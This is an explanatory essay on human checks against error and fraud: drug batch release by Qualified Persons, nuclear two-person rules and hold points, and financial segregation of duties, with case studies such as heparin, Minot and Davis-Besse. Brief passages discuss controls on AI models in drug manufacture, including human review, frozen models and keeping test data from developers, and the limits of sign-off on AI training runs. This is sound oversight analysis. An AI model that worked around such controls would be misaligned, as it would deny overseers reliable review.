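Suppose a factory makes 400,000 blood-pressure tablets. Operators weigh, mix, dry, press and pack the ingredients, entering quantities, times and temperatures in the batch record at each step. On the second day the dryer runs eight degrees above its limit for 20 minutes, and the operator reports this as a deviation. The quality department traces it to a faulty temperature probe, replaces the probe, and checks whether it affected earlier batches. Because heat can break down the active ingredient, the laboratory tests extra samples for breakdown products, alongside its usual tests of identity, strength and purity.

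Suppose also that the marketing authorisation allows a strength between 95% and 105% of the labelled amount. If the laboratory finds 99%, and breakdown products are within their limit, the QP may certify the batch despite the overheating. Annex 16 allows this for an unexpected deviation if the batch meets its registered specifications, the company has investigated thoroughly and corrected the cause, and the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. The QP should also consider whether the company needs to test samples from the batch over the following years. If the laboratory finds 93%, the batch fails its specification and the QP must refuse to certify it, even if she thinks the shortfall is harmless.

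A company whose batch fails a test may be tempted to repeat the test. Because samples vary, a substandard batch might have a 20% chance of passing any one test. If the company tests it five times and reports only the best result, the batch has a 67% chance of passing (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). In 1993 Alfred Wolin, an American federal judge, ruled against the generic-drug maker Barr Laboratories over such practices and held that a firm must investigate a failure before it discounts the result. A QP can enforce this principle only if she sees the failed results as well as the final one.

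When the QP is satisfied, she signs a certificate that names the product, the batch number and the destination countries, and enters the certification in the register. The company may move the batch to saleable stock only after both steps. Until then, physical separation, labels or a validated computer system must keep it from being sold. If the QP is ill or undecided, the batch stays unreleased, whereas a first clinical trial in the United States can start by default.

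If a QP refuses to certify a batch, the company may destroy it or, if its authorisation permits, reprocess it. Annex 16 does not forbid the company from asking another of its QPs to review the refused batch. The second QP would have to certify the batch in her own name and answer for her decision if an inspector later compared it with the first. That is some deterrent, but a stricter rule would require the company to tell the authorities whenever it sought a second opinion.

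### Signing for work done elsewhere

On the certificate, the QP declares that "all the manufacturing stages" complied fully with GMP. She must personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that she has met any additional national requirements, and that the certification is in the register. She is also responsible for 21 further points listed in Annex 16, including test results, investigations and supplier audits, but may delegate this work to trained staff or outside firms. The European Commission accepts that a QP will have to rely on the company's quality system, provided she has continuing assurance that her reliance is well founded.

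Few modern medicines come from a single factory. The blood-pressure tablets might be made in India with an active ingredient from China, put into blister packs in Spain and certified in Ireland. The Spanish site must have its own QP, who signs a confirmation that the packaging met the rules and takes responsibility for that step. A written agreement between the QPs sets out who assesses the effect of any deviation. The Irish QP can then rely on the confirmation without going to Spain.

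China and India have no QPs under EU law to sign such confirmations, so the Irish QP relies on audits of the factories there, which contractors often carry out. She should ensure that somebody has assessed and approved each audit report in writing, and she should know about any finding that critically affects quality before she certifies a batch. She also needs a record, preferably a diagram, of everyone in the supply chain, including the subcontractors who sterilise components.

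The laboratory analysis that the EU requires on import is valuable because it doesn't depend on the foreign factory's records. Even so, a company may take the samples at the foreign factory if it can show that they still represent the batch after shipping and periodically checks this with samples taken on arrival. If several shipments come from the same bulk batch, their QPs may rely on tests of the first shipment if they document the justification. The EU also waives the analysis for medicines from countries whose controls it recognises as equivalent, including many medicines from the United States.

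These allowances avoid duplicate work, but a certificate that rests on many reports is less reliable than any one of them. If the QP relies on ten reports and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is only about 90%. The QP also cannot easily tell which report is wrong, because she has not done the work herself. A QP's signature in Dublin is weak evidence of what happened on a particular night shift in a Chinese factory, but better evidence that the company audits the factory and follows up on what the auditors find.

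No single person could watch every stage, but a QP is still worth having. Without one, each firm in the chain could answer for its own step while nobody checked whether the steps fitted together. The QP is entitled to see the documents from all the firms. Under Annex 16, one purpose of controlling batch release is to ensure that investigators can readily identify the QPs involved if a batch turns out to be defective. The company that holds the marketing authorisation remains ultimately responsible for the product's safety and efficacy.

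### The American quality unit

American law has no equivalent of the QP. Section 211.22 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires each manufacturer to have a "quality control unit" with authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs, including drugs that contractors made for it. The unit must also approve the procedures and specifications that affect quality. Under section 211.192, the unit must review the production and laboratory records before the company releases a batch, and the company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy.

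The company decides who belongs to the unit, which can be one person or a whole department. Members need suitable education, training or experience, but no particular degree, and they hold no licence that the state can suspend. The FDA acts mainly against the company, for instance by seizing its products or blocking its imports. Senior managers can also be prosecuted, under a statute that covers both food and drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others.

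An American quality control unit has authority over production from the first ingredient onwards, and it can function when one member is away. A QP sees the batch later but has a stronger personal reason to refuse release, because she must sign the certification herself and could lose her right to practise. Companies that sell in both markets need both arrangements. There is little direct evidence on which produces safer medicines, and some of the worst batches of the past twenty years passed both kinds of review.

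### Bad batches with good papers

Failures of batch release are better documented than successes, because companies rarely announce that their QP refused a batch. The known failures show which problems the paperwork and standard tests could not reveal.

In the winter of 2007–08, American patients on dialysis began having sudden allergic-type reactions after receiving heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. Baxter, which sold most of the suspect heparin, recalled its product. The active ingredient came from a plant in Changzhou, China, and someone in its supply chain had mixed in oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a much cheaper substance. By April 2008 the FDA had received reports of 81 deaths that followed such reactions, though it could not attribute each one to the contaminant.

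The standard test for heparin measured how well a sample slowed clotting. The contaminant also slowed clotting, so a laboratory could perform the test correctly and still pass a contaminated batch. Scientists identified the contaminant with nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals a molecule's structure. The FDA had approved the Changzhou plant without a visit because it confused the plant with another of a similar name. An inspection might not have caught the contaminant, though, because the adulteration probably took place before the material reached the plant. Contaminated heparin also turned up in at least ten other countries, including Germany, where QPs certify every batch. The authorities that set drug purity standards then added tests that can distinguish heparin from substances that mimic it.

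Valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, became contaminated without any fraud in its production. In November 2011 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai approved a new process to increase yield and cut costs. The process produced traces of NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Routine purity tests targeted the impurities chemists expected, which did not include NDMA. The NDMA was discovered in June 2018, after a customer asked about an unidentified peak in a test chart.

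The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported an average of 60 parts per million of NDMA in Huahai's valsartan. At the highest daily dose of 320 milligrams, that is 19.2 micrograms of NDMA a day, or 200 times the limit of 0.096 micrograms that regulators later set. The agency estimated one extra case of cancer for every 5,000 patients who took this dose daily for seven years.

A QP who certified valsartan tablets in 2015 would have seen an authorised process, a European certificate for the active ingredient and passing test results. The best chance to prevent the harm came earlier, when the process changed and a chemist could have predicted the new reaction's possible by-products. The FDA later faulted Huahai for not adequately assessing them. Annex 16 requires an evaluation of any change to manufacturing, but the QP may delegate it. Certification compares a batch with a specification, so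 it cannot make up for gaps in the specification, and AI models have no such specification.

At the Indian company Ranbaxy, the records themselves were false. Dinesh Thakur, a manager there, helped review the company's data in 2004 and found invented data for many products. He took his evidence to the FDA the following year. In 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from two Ranbaxy plants, and in 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The criminal and civil penalties came to $500 million. Ranbaxy admitted that it had run some stability tests, which determine a drug's shelf life, weeks or months after the dates it had reported. It also admitted running some tests within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart.

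A reviewer of Ranbaxy's reports would have seen a complete series of passing results. The EU's analysis on import could detect a tablet that was too weak on arrival, but not one that would lose its strength a year later. Someone had to compare the reports with the laboratory's original instrument files and sample logs to uncover this fraud, or hear from a person who knew about it. Thakur's disclosure was decisive, but the guilty plea came eight years later.

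### AI in the medicine factory

In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on draft rules for AI in medicine production, Annex 22 to the GMP guide, as RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reports. Inspectors at EMA wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates.

The PIC/S draft covers models with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static models, which do not change during use, and requires that they always give the same output for the same input. A model trained to spot cracked vials and then frozen could qualify. Under the draft, large language models, other generative AI and models that continue to learn during use should not be used for these critical tasks. It allows language models in less critical work, where trained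 staff remain responsible for judging whether the output is fit for its purpose.

The limit exists because a company tests a model before use, and those tests are weak evidence of how the model will perform once it has changed. This is a stronger argument against continuous learning than against language models as such, because a company can freeze a language model and make it always choose the most probable next word. But a trivial change in the wording of a question may still change the model's answer, which makes it harder to test than a model that sorts vials into cracked and whole.

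The draft is unusually precise about human review. A company may test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a person who makes the decision. But it must then define that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and performance as it would for any other manual task. Depending on the risk, someone may have to check every output. The draft thus requires evidence that the reviewer does the job well, whereas many company policies require only that a human be present. A model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company that doesn't know how many defects its human inspectors miss would have to measure that first.

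The draft also calls for keeping staff who have seen the test data out of the model's training. A company too small to do this must pair anyone who has seen the data and works on training with a colleague who has not seen it. Otherwise a developer could tune the model to the test, and a high score would be weak evidence of how the model will perform on new batches.

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on language models and preferred rules based on risk and intended use. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, EMA then decided to reassess the ban and called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect expert advice. *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, still treated the text as a consultation draft when it was updated on 19 October. The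 limits could therefore be loosened before they take effect.

An AI system cannot be a QP, whatever the final text allows, because the directive requires a person with a degree and practical experience. It could take over much of the work behind the certificate, such as checking batch records or sorting deviations by risk. The trade commentary *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* expects the reform's "regulatory sandboxes", supervised trials of new technology, to be open to AI-driven quality-control release. A QP in such a trial would need the same continuing assurance about the model that Annex 16 now requires for the rest of the quality system.

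## Two-person control and hold points in nuclear operations

A Qualified Person decides from records whether a finished drug batch may leave the factory. With a nuclear weapon, reviewing records would be too late, because a wrong act could take seconds and be irreversible. The US armed forces therefore require a second person to watch the work as it happens. At nuclear power stations, hundreds of people may work on a reactor during a shutdown, mostly out of one another's sight, so inspectors instead hold up their work at marked steps. Only licensed operators may handle the controls.

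### Two people at the weapon

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) calls the area around a weapon a "no-lone zone". Nobody may be there without a second person, and their commander must have authorised both. Each must be trained for the task, know its safety requirements and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. A cook could not serve as a technician's second person, for example, because he couldn't tell a wrong connection from a right one. Anyone who sees a wrong act must stop it at once and report it.

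Staff must report a violation whenever a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened to it. This makes the rule much easier to enforce, because nobody has to prove what the person did while alone. The Air Force allows a person to be out of sight briefly if they could not have reached anything important, such as while using a lavatory inside the zone.

Other provisions stop a pair from giving less protection than it appears to. Two people who each have only interim certification may not form a pair. A guard who controls the entrance does not count as the second person for somebody inside. An unqualified visitor needs two escorts who can recognise a wrong act. Where the Air Force secures a storage area with two padlocks, no one person may have the means to open both. People cleared for the Energy Department's most sensitive information on how someone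 might set off a weapon without authority may not join a pair with access to a weapon.

A second person offers little protection if they are drunk, in debt to a foreign agent or willing to help the first person do wrong. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, describes how people are screened before they are given nuclear duties. Officials investigate candidates' backgrounds, check their health, personnel files and professional qualifications, and interview them. They periodically re-evaluate the people they accept, and remove from nuclear duties anyone who no longer meets the standard. This screening can find a criminal record or a drinking problem, but it is much less likely to find a person who has given no sign of what they intend, which is one reason to have screened people work in pairs.

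The Department of Defense allows departures from established procedures only in an emergency. The Air Force adds that a war-plan exercise is not an emergency, so a unit may not drop the second person to finish a drill faster.

### Codes from outside and keys turned together

Two-person control can still fail if the two people conspire or someone stronger takes the weapon from them. In 1960 members of a congressional committee visited NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs, in some cases guarded by one young American sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, these "permissive action links" prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon until someone enters an authorised code.

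The code arrives with the order to use the weapon, so a crew that wanted to go ahead without approval would not have it. A factory worker, by contrast, can continue working without a required signature. A coded lock is much harder to ignore than a signature requirement, but its protection depends on how well the people who hold the code guard it.

Weapon designers also wanted to prevent an accident from producing the same signal as an order. Modern American warheads contain two switches called stronglinks, which block the electricity needed for a detonation. One lets the current through only when it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses. The weapon cannot store that pattern, so a human must enter it. The other responds to the weapon's flight path. According to the Department of Defense, the chance that a natural source such as lightning would activate a stronglink is far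 below one in a million.

For land-based missiles, the two-person rule extends to the launch itself. Two officers staff each underground launch centre, and they must turn their keys at almost the same moment. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both in time. A launch normally also requires the crew of a second centre to turn their keys. If only one centre sends the command, other crews have time to cancel it. So an unauthorised launch would take at least four officers, as well as the codes.

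It is disputed whether the missile codes were always secret. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s and later a researcher, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. He claimed that the command feared delay in a war more than an unauthorised launch, and that it kept the zeros until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair stood by his account. The public evidence consists mainly of his recollection and the Air Force's denial, so the question remains open. If Blair was right, the lock was in place for more than a decade, but any crew member could have opened it.

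### Nobody reviews the president's judgement

All these precautions establish that an order is real, but they do not require anyone to agree that it is wise. According to the Congressional Research Service, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and he needs no one's consent. He proves his identity with codes on a card he carries. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

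Officers are bound to obey only legal orders, and a general could question whether a strike was necessary or proportionate. The Congressional Research Service expects such doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. There may be little time to consult, however. A long-range missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten to decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has said the system is "not designed to debate the decision".

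In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It held that a launch officer did not need to know. A crew that stopped to judge each order would weaken the threat of retaliation, on which deterrence depends. But this leaves the most important decision in the system to one person, although the rules require two people to be present for a task as minor as repairing a cable.

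Defenders of sole authority argue that the ability to respond quickly deters attacks, and that a president may still choose to wait. Critics point to several false warnings of attack during the Cold War. Most participants in the debate accept that there would be no time to consult Congress once missiles were on the way, so the dispute is mainly about an American first strike. Bills introduced in 2025 would prevent the president from launching a first strike without a congressional declaration of war.

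A rule that two engineers must consent before an AI training run starts could have the same gap. It would stop either engineer from starting the run alone, but if both only confirm that the instruction came from the right manager, nobody has considered whether the run should take place.

### Six warheads from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody on board knew about. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. The bomber carried twelve missiles on two pylons, one under each wing, but technicians had removed the warheads from the missiles on only one pylon.

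Planners at Minot had substituted one pylon for another because some of the substitute's parts were closer to expiry. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), that change did not reach the documents that crews used each day. Major General Douglas Raaberg, who investigated for the Air Force, found in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* (2007) that staff ignored their signed weekly schedule and worked from informal slides. The schedule for 29 August listed the wrong pylon for the handling crew to collect.

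The procedures allowed for such a mistake. Several people should have checked the missiles themselves, as the two inquiries describe:

| Who | What they should have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the shelter | Shine a torch through a small window in every missile and read the payload label, which takes about 45 minutes for a shelter | Left with the pylon after about 22 minutes |
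| Tow crew | Verify the payload before hooking up the trailer | Hooked it up without doing so |
| Munitions control | Look up the pylon's status before allowing the move | Allowed the move without looking |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payload before accepting the load | Accepted it unverified |
| Bomber's radar navigator | Check every missile | Checked one, on the pylon without warheads |

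The pylons could also be told apart by sight, because the harmless one had a paper sign on each side and the nuclear one had none. While the crew was at the shelters, a woman from the workshop that prepared the missiles told a supervisor by phone that the second pylon had not been through her shop. He promised to get back to her. The first schedule he looked at did not list the pylon, but a colleague told him it was the wrong schedule, and another one did list it. He took no further action, although the only useful check was to look at the missiles. Raaberg concluded that she would have stopped the move immediately if he had called her back.

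After landing, the bomber stood at Barksdale for nine hours before anyone noticed the warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The crew that came to unload it followed the procedure and found them. Although the earlier human checks had failed, safeguards built into the equipment would have kept the bomber's crew from arming or launching the missiles. The crew could still have dropped them in an emergency.

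People worked together throughout, so these events did not depend on anyone being alone with a warhead. They all believed the missiles were harmless. A second person protects against an act that one of the two recognises as wrong, and here neither did. The later checks also added little because each crew could assume that the previous one had looked. How much a second check protects in such a case depends on how often both checkers make the same mistake.

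The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, traced the failure to small shortcuts that had built up over years. Crews had begun to hook up trailers before the first check was finished. A sheet of paper had replaced the placards on several sides of a pylon and the orange cones around it. Some airmen did not think the instruction to "verify" a payload required them to look at it. The Air Force had also dropped a rule that each crew taking over the weapons compare serial numbers and sign for them, which would have made the crew look at all six missiles. It kept that rule for the warheads of land-based missiles, which regularly leave the base, but not for bomber weapons, which normally moved only within it.

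Inspectors had not caught the decline. Minot had passed most of its major nuclear inspections since 1996, some with top marks, and Raaberg found no clear sign in the reports that the base was lax. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Defense Science Board's inquiry, told the Senate that inspections had become too narrow, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Some required the base to prepare as few as one aircraft. A surprise test in June 2007 was more informative. A two-person crew failed it on the same checks that the shelter crew skipped in August, and one sergeant was on both crews.

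The Air Force relieved several commanders (DVIDS, *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*). It also emerged that missile components had gone to Taiwan by mistake in 2006. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed in 2008, blamed both incidents on a serious decline in expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work. The Defense Science Board had reached a similar conclusion and noted that the Pentagon had received credible warnings of the decline for at least a decade.

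### Cheating at Malmstrom

The two-person rule assumes that each member of a pair knows the work and will report the other. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on tests of that knowledge. Investigators looking into drug use had found test answers on officers' phones.

Four officers at Malmstrom had shared answers by text message, and the cheating may have gone back to November 2011. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), the inquiry grew to cover 100 officers. Reviewers examined 88 cases and substantiated 79, including those of officers who had known about the cheating and not reported it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014) reports that the base had roughly 190 launch officers, so the substantiated cases amounted to about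 40% of them.

The officers probably knew enough to pass and cheated to get perfect scores and advance their careers. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders wanted 100% and sometimes used the scores alone to decide promotions. When 472 officers across the missile force retook the test at short notice, 95.6% passed, in line with earlier years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. That figure may leave out officers who were then under suspicion.

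That is less reassuring than it sounds. If everyone scores close to 100%, a commander cannot use the results to find officers who need more training. Dozens of officers whose job included reporting each other's violations had also seen one and not reported it. Copying a test answer is far less serious than helping a colleague misuse a weapon, but their silence is evidence about how readily they would report a friend.

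Their superiors had taught them some of this. The Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that 60.2% of respondents to the investigators' survey agreed to some extent that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour. The investigators also found evidence that instructors at the training base had led students to expect help on tests. The Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom, and the wing commander resigned. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) reports that sixteen officers received formal punishment short of a trial and most of the others received milder reprimands. The Air Force also promised to give less weight to classroom scores and more to performance in the field.

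### Hold points and licensed operators at reactors

At a power reactor, the usual danger is an honest mistake that later work will hide. For example, a welder may leave a metal shaving in a pipe that the next worker seals. The main American rule against this is Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1970 and sets 18 criteria for quality assurance.

The tenth criterion requires that someone other than the person who did the work inspect it. It also provides for hold points, steps in a work plan beyond which work may not proceed without the consent of a designated representative. In the pipe example, the plan could put a hold point after cleaning and before welding. The crew would then call an inspector and wait until she had looked inside the pipe and signed the plan. Many plans also contain witness points, where the crew must invite the inspector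 but may continue if she doesn't come.

The inspector works for the power company or one of its contractors, so the first criterion requires that quality staff have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety, and that they report to managers senior enough to give them that independence. A separate rule forbids companies from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also stations its own inspectors at every plant.

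Such protection can fail during construction. At the Zimmer plant in Ohio, federal investigators found in 1981 that construction workers had harassed quality inspectors, even pouring water on them, and that records of the work were unreliable. In 1982 the NRC stopped safety-related construction. The plant was about 97% complete, but its owners could not show at an acceptable cost that the hidden work was sound, so they converted it to burn coal, although nobody had proved that the reactor would have been dangerous.

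The NRC licenses each person who operates a reactor. Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test, and once licensed they must keep training and pass further tests. Only a licensed operator, or a trainee supervised by one, may handle the controls. Anyone using other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs the consent of the operator on duty. A senior operator, who holds a higher licence, must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. These operators are more like the Qualified Person than like a missile crew, because the state can take away their right to do the job.

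### An exception for emergencies

Since 1983, section 50.54(x) has allowed a plant to depart from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. For example, if a fire cuts power to a cooling pump, the quickest remedy might be to connect the pump to a generator that the licence reserves for something else. Under section 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. The plant must then notify the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour at most.

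The exception is narrow, since saving money or time does not justify a departure from the rules. The person who approves the departure is on site and understands the reactor, so operators do not have to wait for headquarters. Prompt reporting lets the regulator question the decision while memories and instrument records are fresh. Without the exception, operators would have to choose between obeying the rules and preventing an accident, and those who broke the rules would have reason to hide it.

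### Davis-Besse and the inspection that waited

The NRC had the authority to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2001, and its staff had drafted the order. Earlier that year, inspectors at another plant had found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The NRC asked the plants at highest risk to inspect their lids by the end of December. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March, because stopping earlier would cost it millions of dollars in lost power. The two sides agreed that the reactor would shut down on 16 February 2002.

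In March 2002, workers found a football-sized hole in the lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, operators would have had to rely on the emergency cooling system. NRC analysts later estimated a chance of about 6 in 1,000 that the plant's defects would have led to core damage over the previous year.

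The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was largely due to a wish to spare FirstEnergy the expense. He also found that staff had, in effect, required absolute proof of danger before they would shut the plant, although the law let them act when they lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The agency's chairman rejected the criticism and defended the decision as a technical judgement. Whichever account is right, the default worked against the inspection, because the reactor could keep running unless somebody ordered it to stop. A hold point reverses that default by stopping work until somebody approves its continuation.

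FirstEnergy had also told the staff that its earlier inspections were more complete than they were. Dried boric acid had blocked the view of part of the lid. Rust in the plant's air filters had been another warning. Engineers had put off for years cutting openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect. The reactor stayed shut for two years. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

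### Tokaimura and the steel buckets

The accident at Tokaimura in Japan happened at a fuel plant rather than a reactor. On 30 September 1999, three workers for the company JCO were preparing a uranium solution for an experimental reactor. If too much uranium collects in one place, each splitting atom sets off at least one more, and a chain reaction begins. To prevent this, the approved process limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium and used a tall, narrow column to mix the solution, because so many neutrons escape through the walls of such a column that a chain reaction cannot continue.

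The column was slow to use, so in the 1990s workers began mixing the uranium in steel buckets instead, and JCO added this method to its manual without asking the government. In September 1999 the crew poured the solution into a wide tank meant for a later stage, which was easier to fill and stir. They had put in about 16 kilograms of uranium when they saw a blue flash. The chain reaction continued on and off for about 20 hours. Two of the three men died of radiation sickness, and the authorities told about 310,000 people nearby to stay indoors.

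The workers had received little training on chain reactions, so they did not know what the column was for and saw it as an inconvenience. The company's manual had already made one unapproved shortcut look official, and nothing bad had happened. The government rarely inspected the plant, and had treated this kind of accident as practically impossible when it licensed the process. An inspector who watched one batch from start to finish would have seen the buckets, but checking the work against JCO's manual would not have shown anything wrong with them.

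### The regulator's deadlines and independence

Davis-Besse raised the question of how firmly the NRC could resist commercial pressure. Since 2025 the NRC has also faced more pressure from the White House. In February 2025 an executive order required independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. The NRC's five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and by law the president may remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of these grounds.

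Another order, in May 2025, required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing reactors running within 12. The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its reviews, and the order called for caps on those fees to enforce the deadlines. A late review would therefore cost the agency money, but the reactor would not be licensed automatically. The order also gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish a broad revision of its regulations.

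Supporters of the changes have a case. The NRC took about three and a half years to review NuScale's small reactor design, and delaying low-carbon power stations does harm, much as delaying drugs does. A deadline may do no harm if the agency has enough staff and can refuse an incomplete application. The danger is that approvals will bunch before the deadline, as Carpenter's group described at the FDA. Commissioners who can lose their jobs for an unwelcome vote are also less able to let a deadline pass.

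Some new reactors will not go through the NRC at first, because a further order of May 2025 set up a programme that lets companies build test reactors with the Energy Department's authorisation instead of an NRC licence. In January 2026, NPR reported that the department had rewritten its internal safety and security orders for these reactors without publishing them, removing hundreds of pages of requirements. The department is also responsible for promoting nuclear power. Congress separated promotion from regulation in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and created the NRC, because critics did not trust one agency to do both.

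## Segregation of duties in finance

Companies segregate financial duties for much the same reason that Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Each employee does a separate job and leaves records that the others can check, whereas the two people at a nuclear weapon must watch each other.

### Four duties and one payment

The four duties are authorisation, recording, custody and reconciliation. Suppose a furniture maker buys €18,000 worth of oak. The purchasing manager authorises the order and, once the warehouse reports the delivery, approves the invoice. The bookkeeper enters the amount and the supplier's account number in the company's records. The treasurer, who has custody of the bank account, sends the money. At the end of the month, an accountant reconciles the records with the bank's and supplier's statements and asks about anything that does not match.

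There are six ways to give two of these duties to one person, and each permits a different fraud:

| Duties combined | What one person could do |
|---|---|
| Authorising and custody | Approve an invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist, and pay it |
| Authorising and recording | Approve an invoice from a company he secretly owns and record a delivery that never came, so that the treasurer pays in good faith |
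| Authorising and reconciling | Approve the same invoice twice, split the extra money with the supplier, and ignore the duplicate at the end of the month |
| Custody and recording | Send money to himself and record it as a purchase of oak |
| Custody and reconciling | Take money and explain the gap as a deposit that the bank has not yet processed |
| Recording and reconciling | Replace the supplier's account number with his own, so that the treasurer pays him, and report that everything matches |

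Reconciliation works because it uses evidence that the other employees do not control. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that a company can count its stock and money and compare the totals with its computer records. An accountant who compared the records only with another printout of them would find no discrepancies.

Even complete separation of duties permits some frauds. If the purchasing manager takes a bribe to buy oak at twice the market price, the treasurer pays a genuine invoice, the bookkeeper records it correctly and the bank statement matches the books. Nobody else is responsible for checking whether the price was fair. Small companies also lack the staff for four separate roles, so the owner often checks the bank statements herself.

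### Rules that a computer can enforce

In a paper-based office, a clerk can get around the separation of duties by filling in a colleague's form. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, described how a computer could prevent this. Most computer security research had served the armed forces, which mainly wanted to keep secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses had more to fear from false or altered data.

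In their model, employees can change important data, such as account balances, only through approved programs. A separate procedure checks that the data are consistent, for example that yesterday's balance plus deposits minus withdrawals equals today's balance. If the accounts are valid at the start, and every approved program keeps valid accounts valid, they remain valid however often people run the programs.

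The computer also keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, program and data, and blocks any combination not on the list. For example, the list might let the treasurer run the payment program on approved invoices but not the approval program on new ones.

Clark and Wilson set out nine rules. The computer enforces four of them: only approved programs may change the data, only listed users may run them, users must prove their identity, and no one who can change a program's permissions may run it. People must certify the other five: the consistency check works, each program keeps the data valid, the list of permissions separates duties, every program writes to a permanent log, and no program accepts invalid data from outside.

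If an administrator lets the treasurer both approve and pay invoices, the computer will enforce that arrangement as strictly as a sensible one. The same is true of access rights in an AI training system.

Many offices also need more flexibility than a fixed list allows. Two clerks may take turns entering and approving payments, as long as neither approves a payment that they entered. The computer must then record who did what to each payment. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, gave an example of a rule of this kind that military-style access controls could not enforce on their own. They also described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but broke Clark and Wilson's rules, so a company can depart from the Clark and Wilson model without losing the protection it was meant to provide.

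### Testing the controls under section 404

Separating jobs and restricting computer permissions don't help much if senior managers can order everyone to break the rules. At the telephone company WorldCom, executives had staff record billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, seven months after the energy company Enron, and Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act the same month.

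Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of companies listed in the United States to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from this second requirement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended the exemption in 2020 to many companies with annual revenue under $100 million.

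To test a rule that a manager must approve every payment, an auditor might pick 25 payments and look for the approvals. If 5% of all payments lacked approval, the auditor would find none of them about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). A signature also doesn't prove that the manager read the invoice, so a good auditor asks what the manager looked at and repeats the check. If the auditor finds a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error in the accounts, the company must disclose it as a "material weakness".

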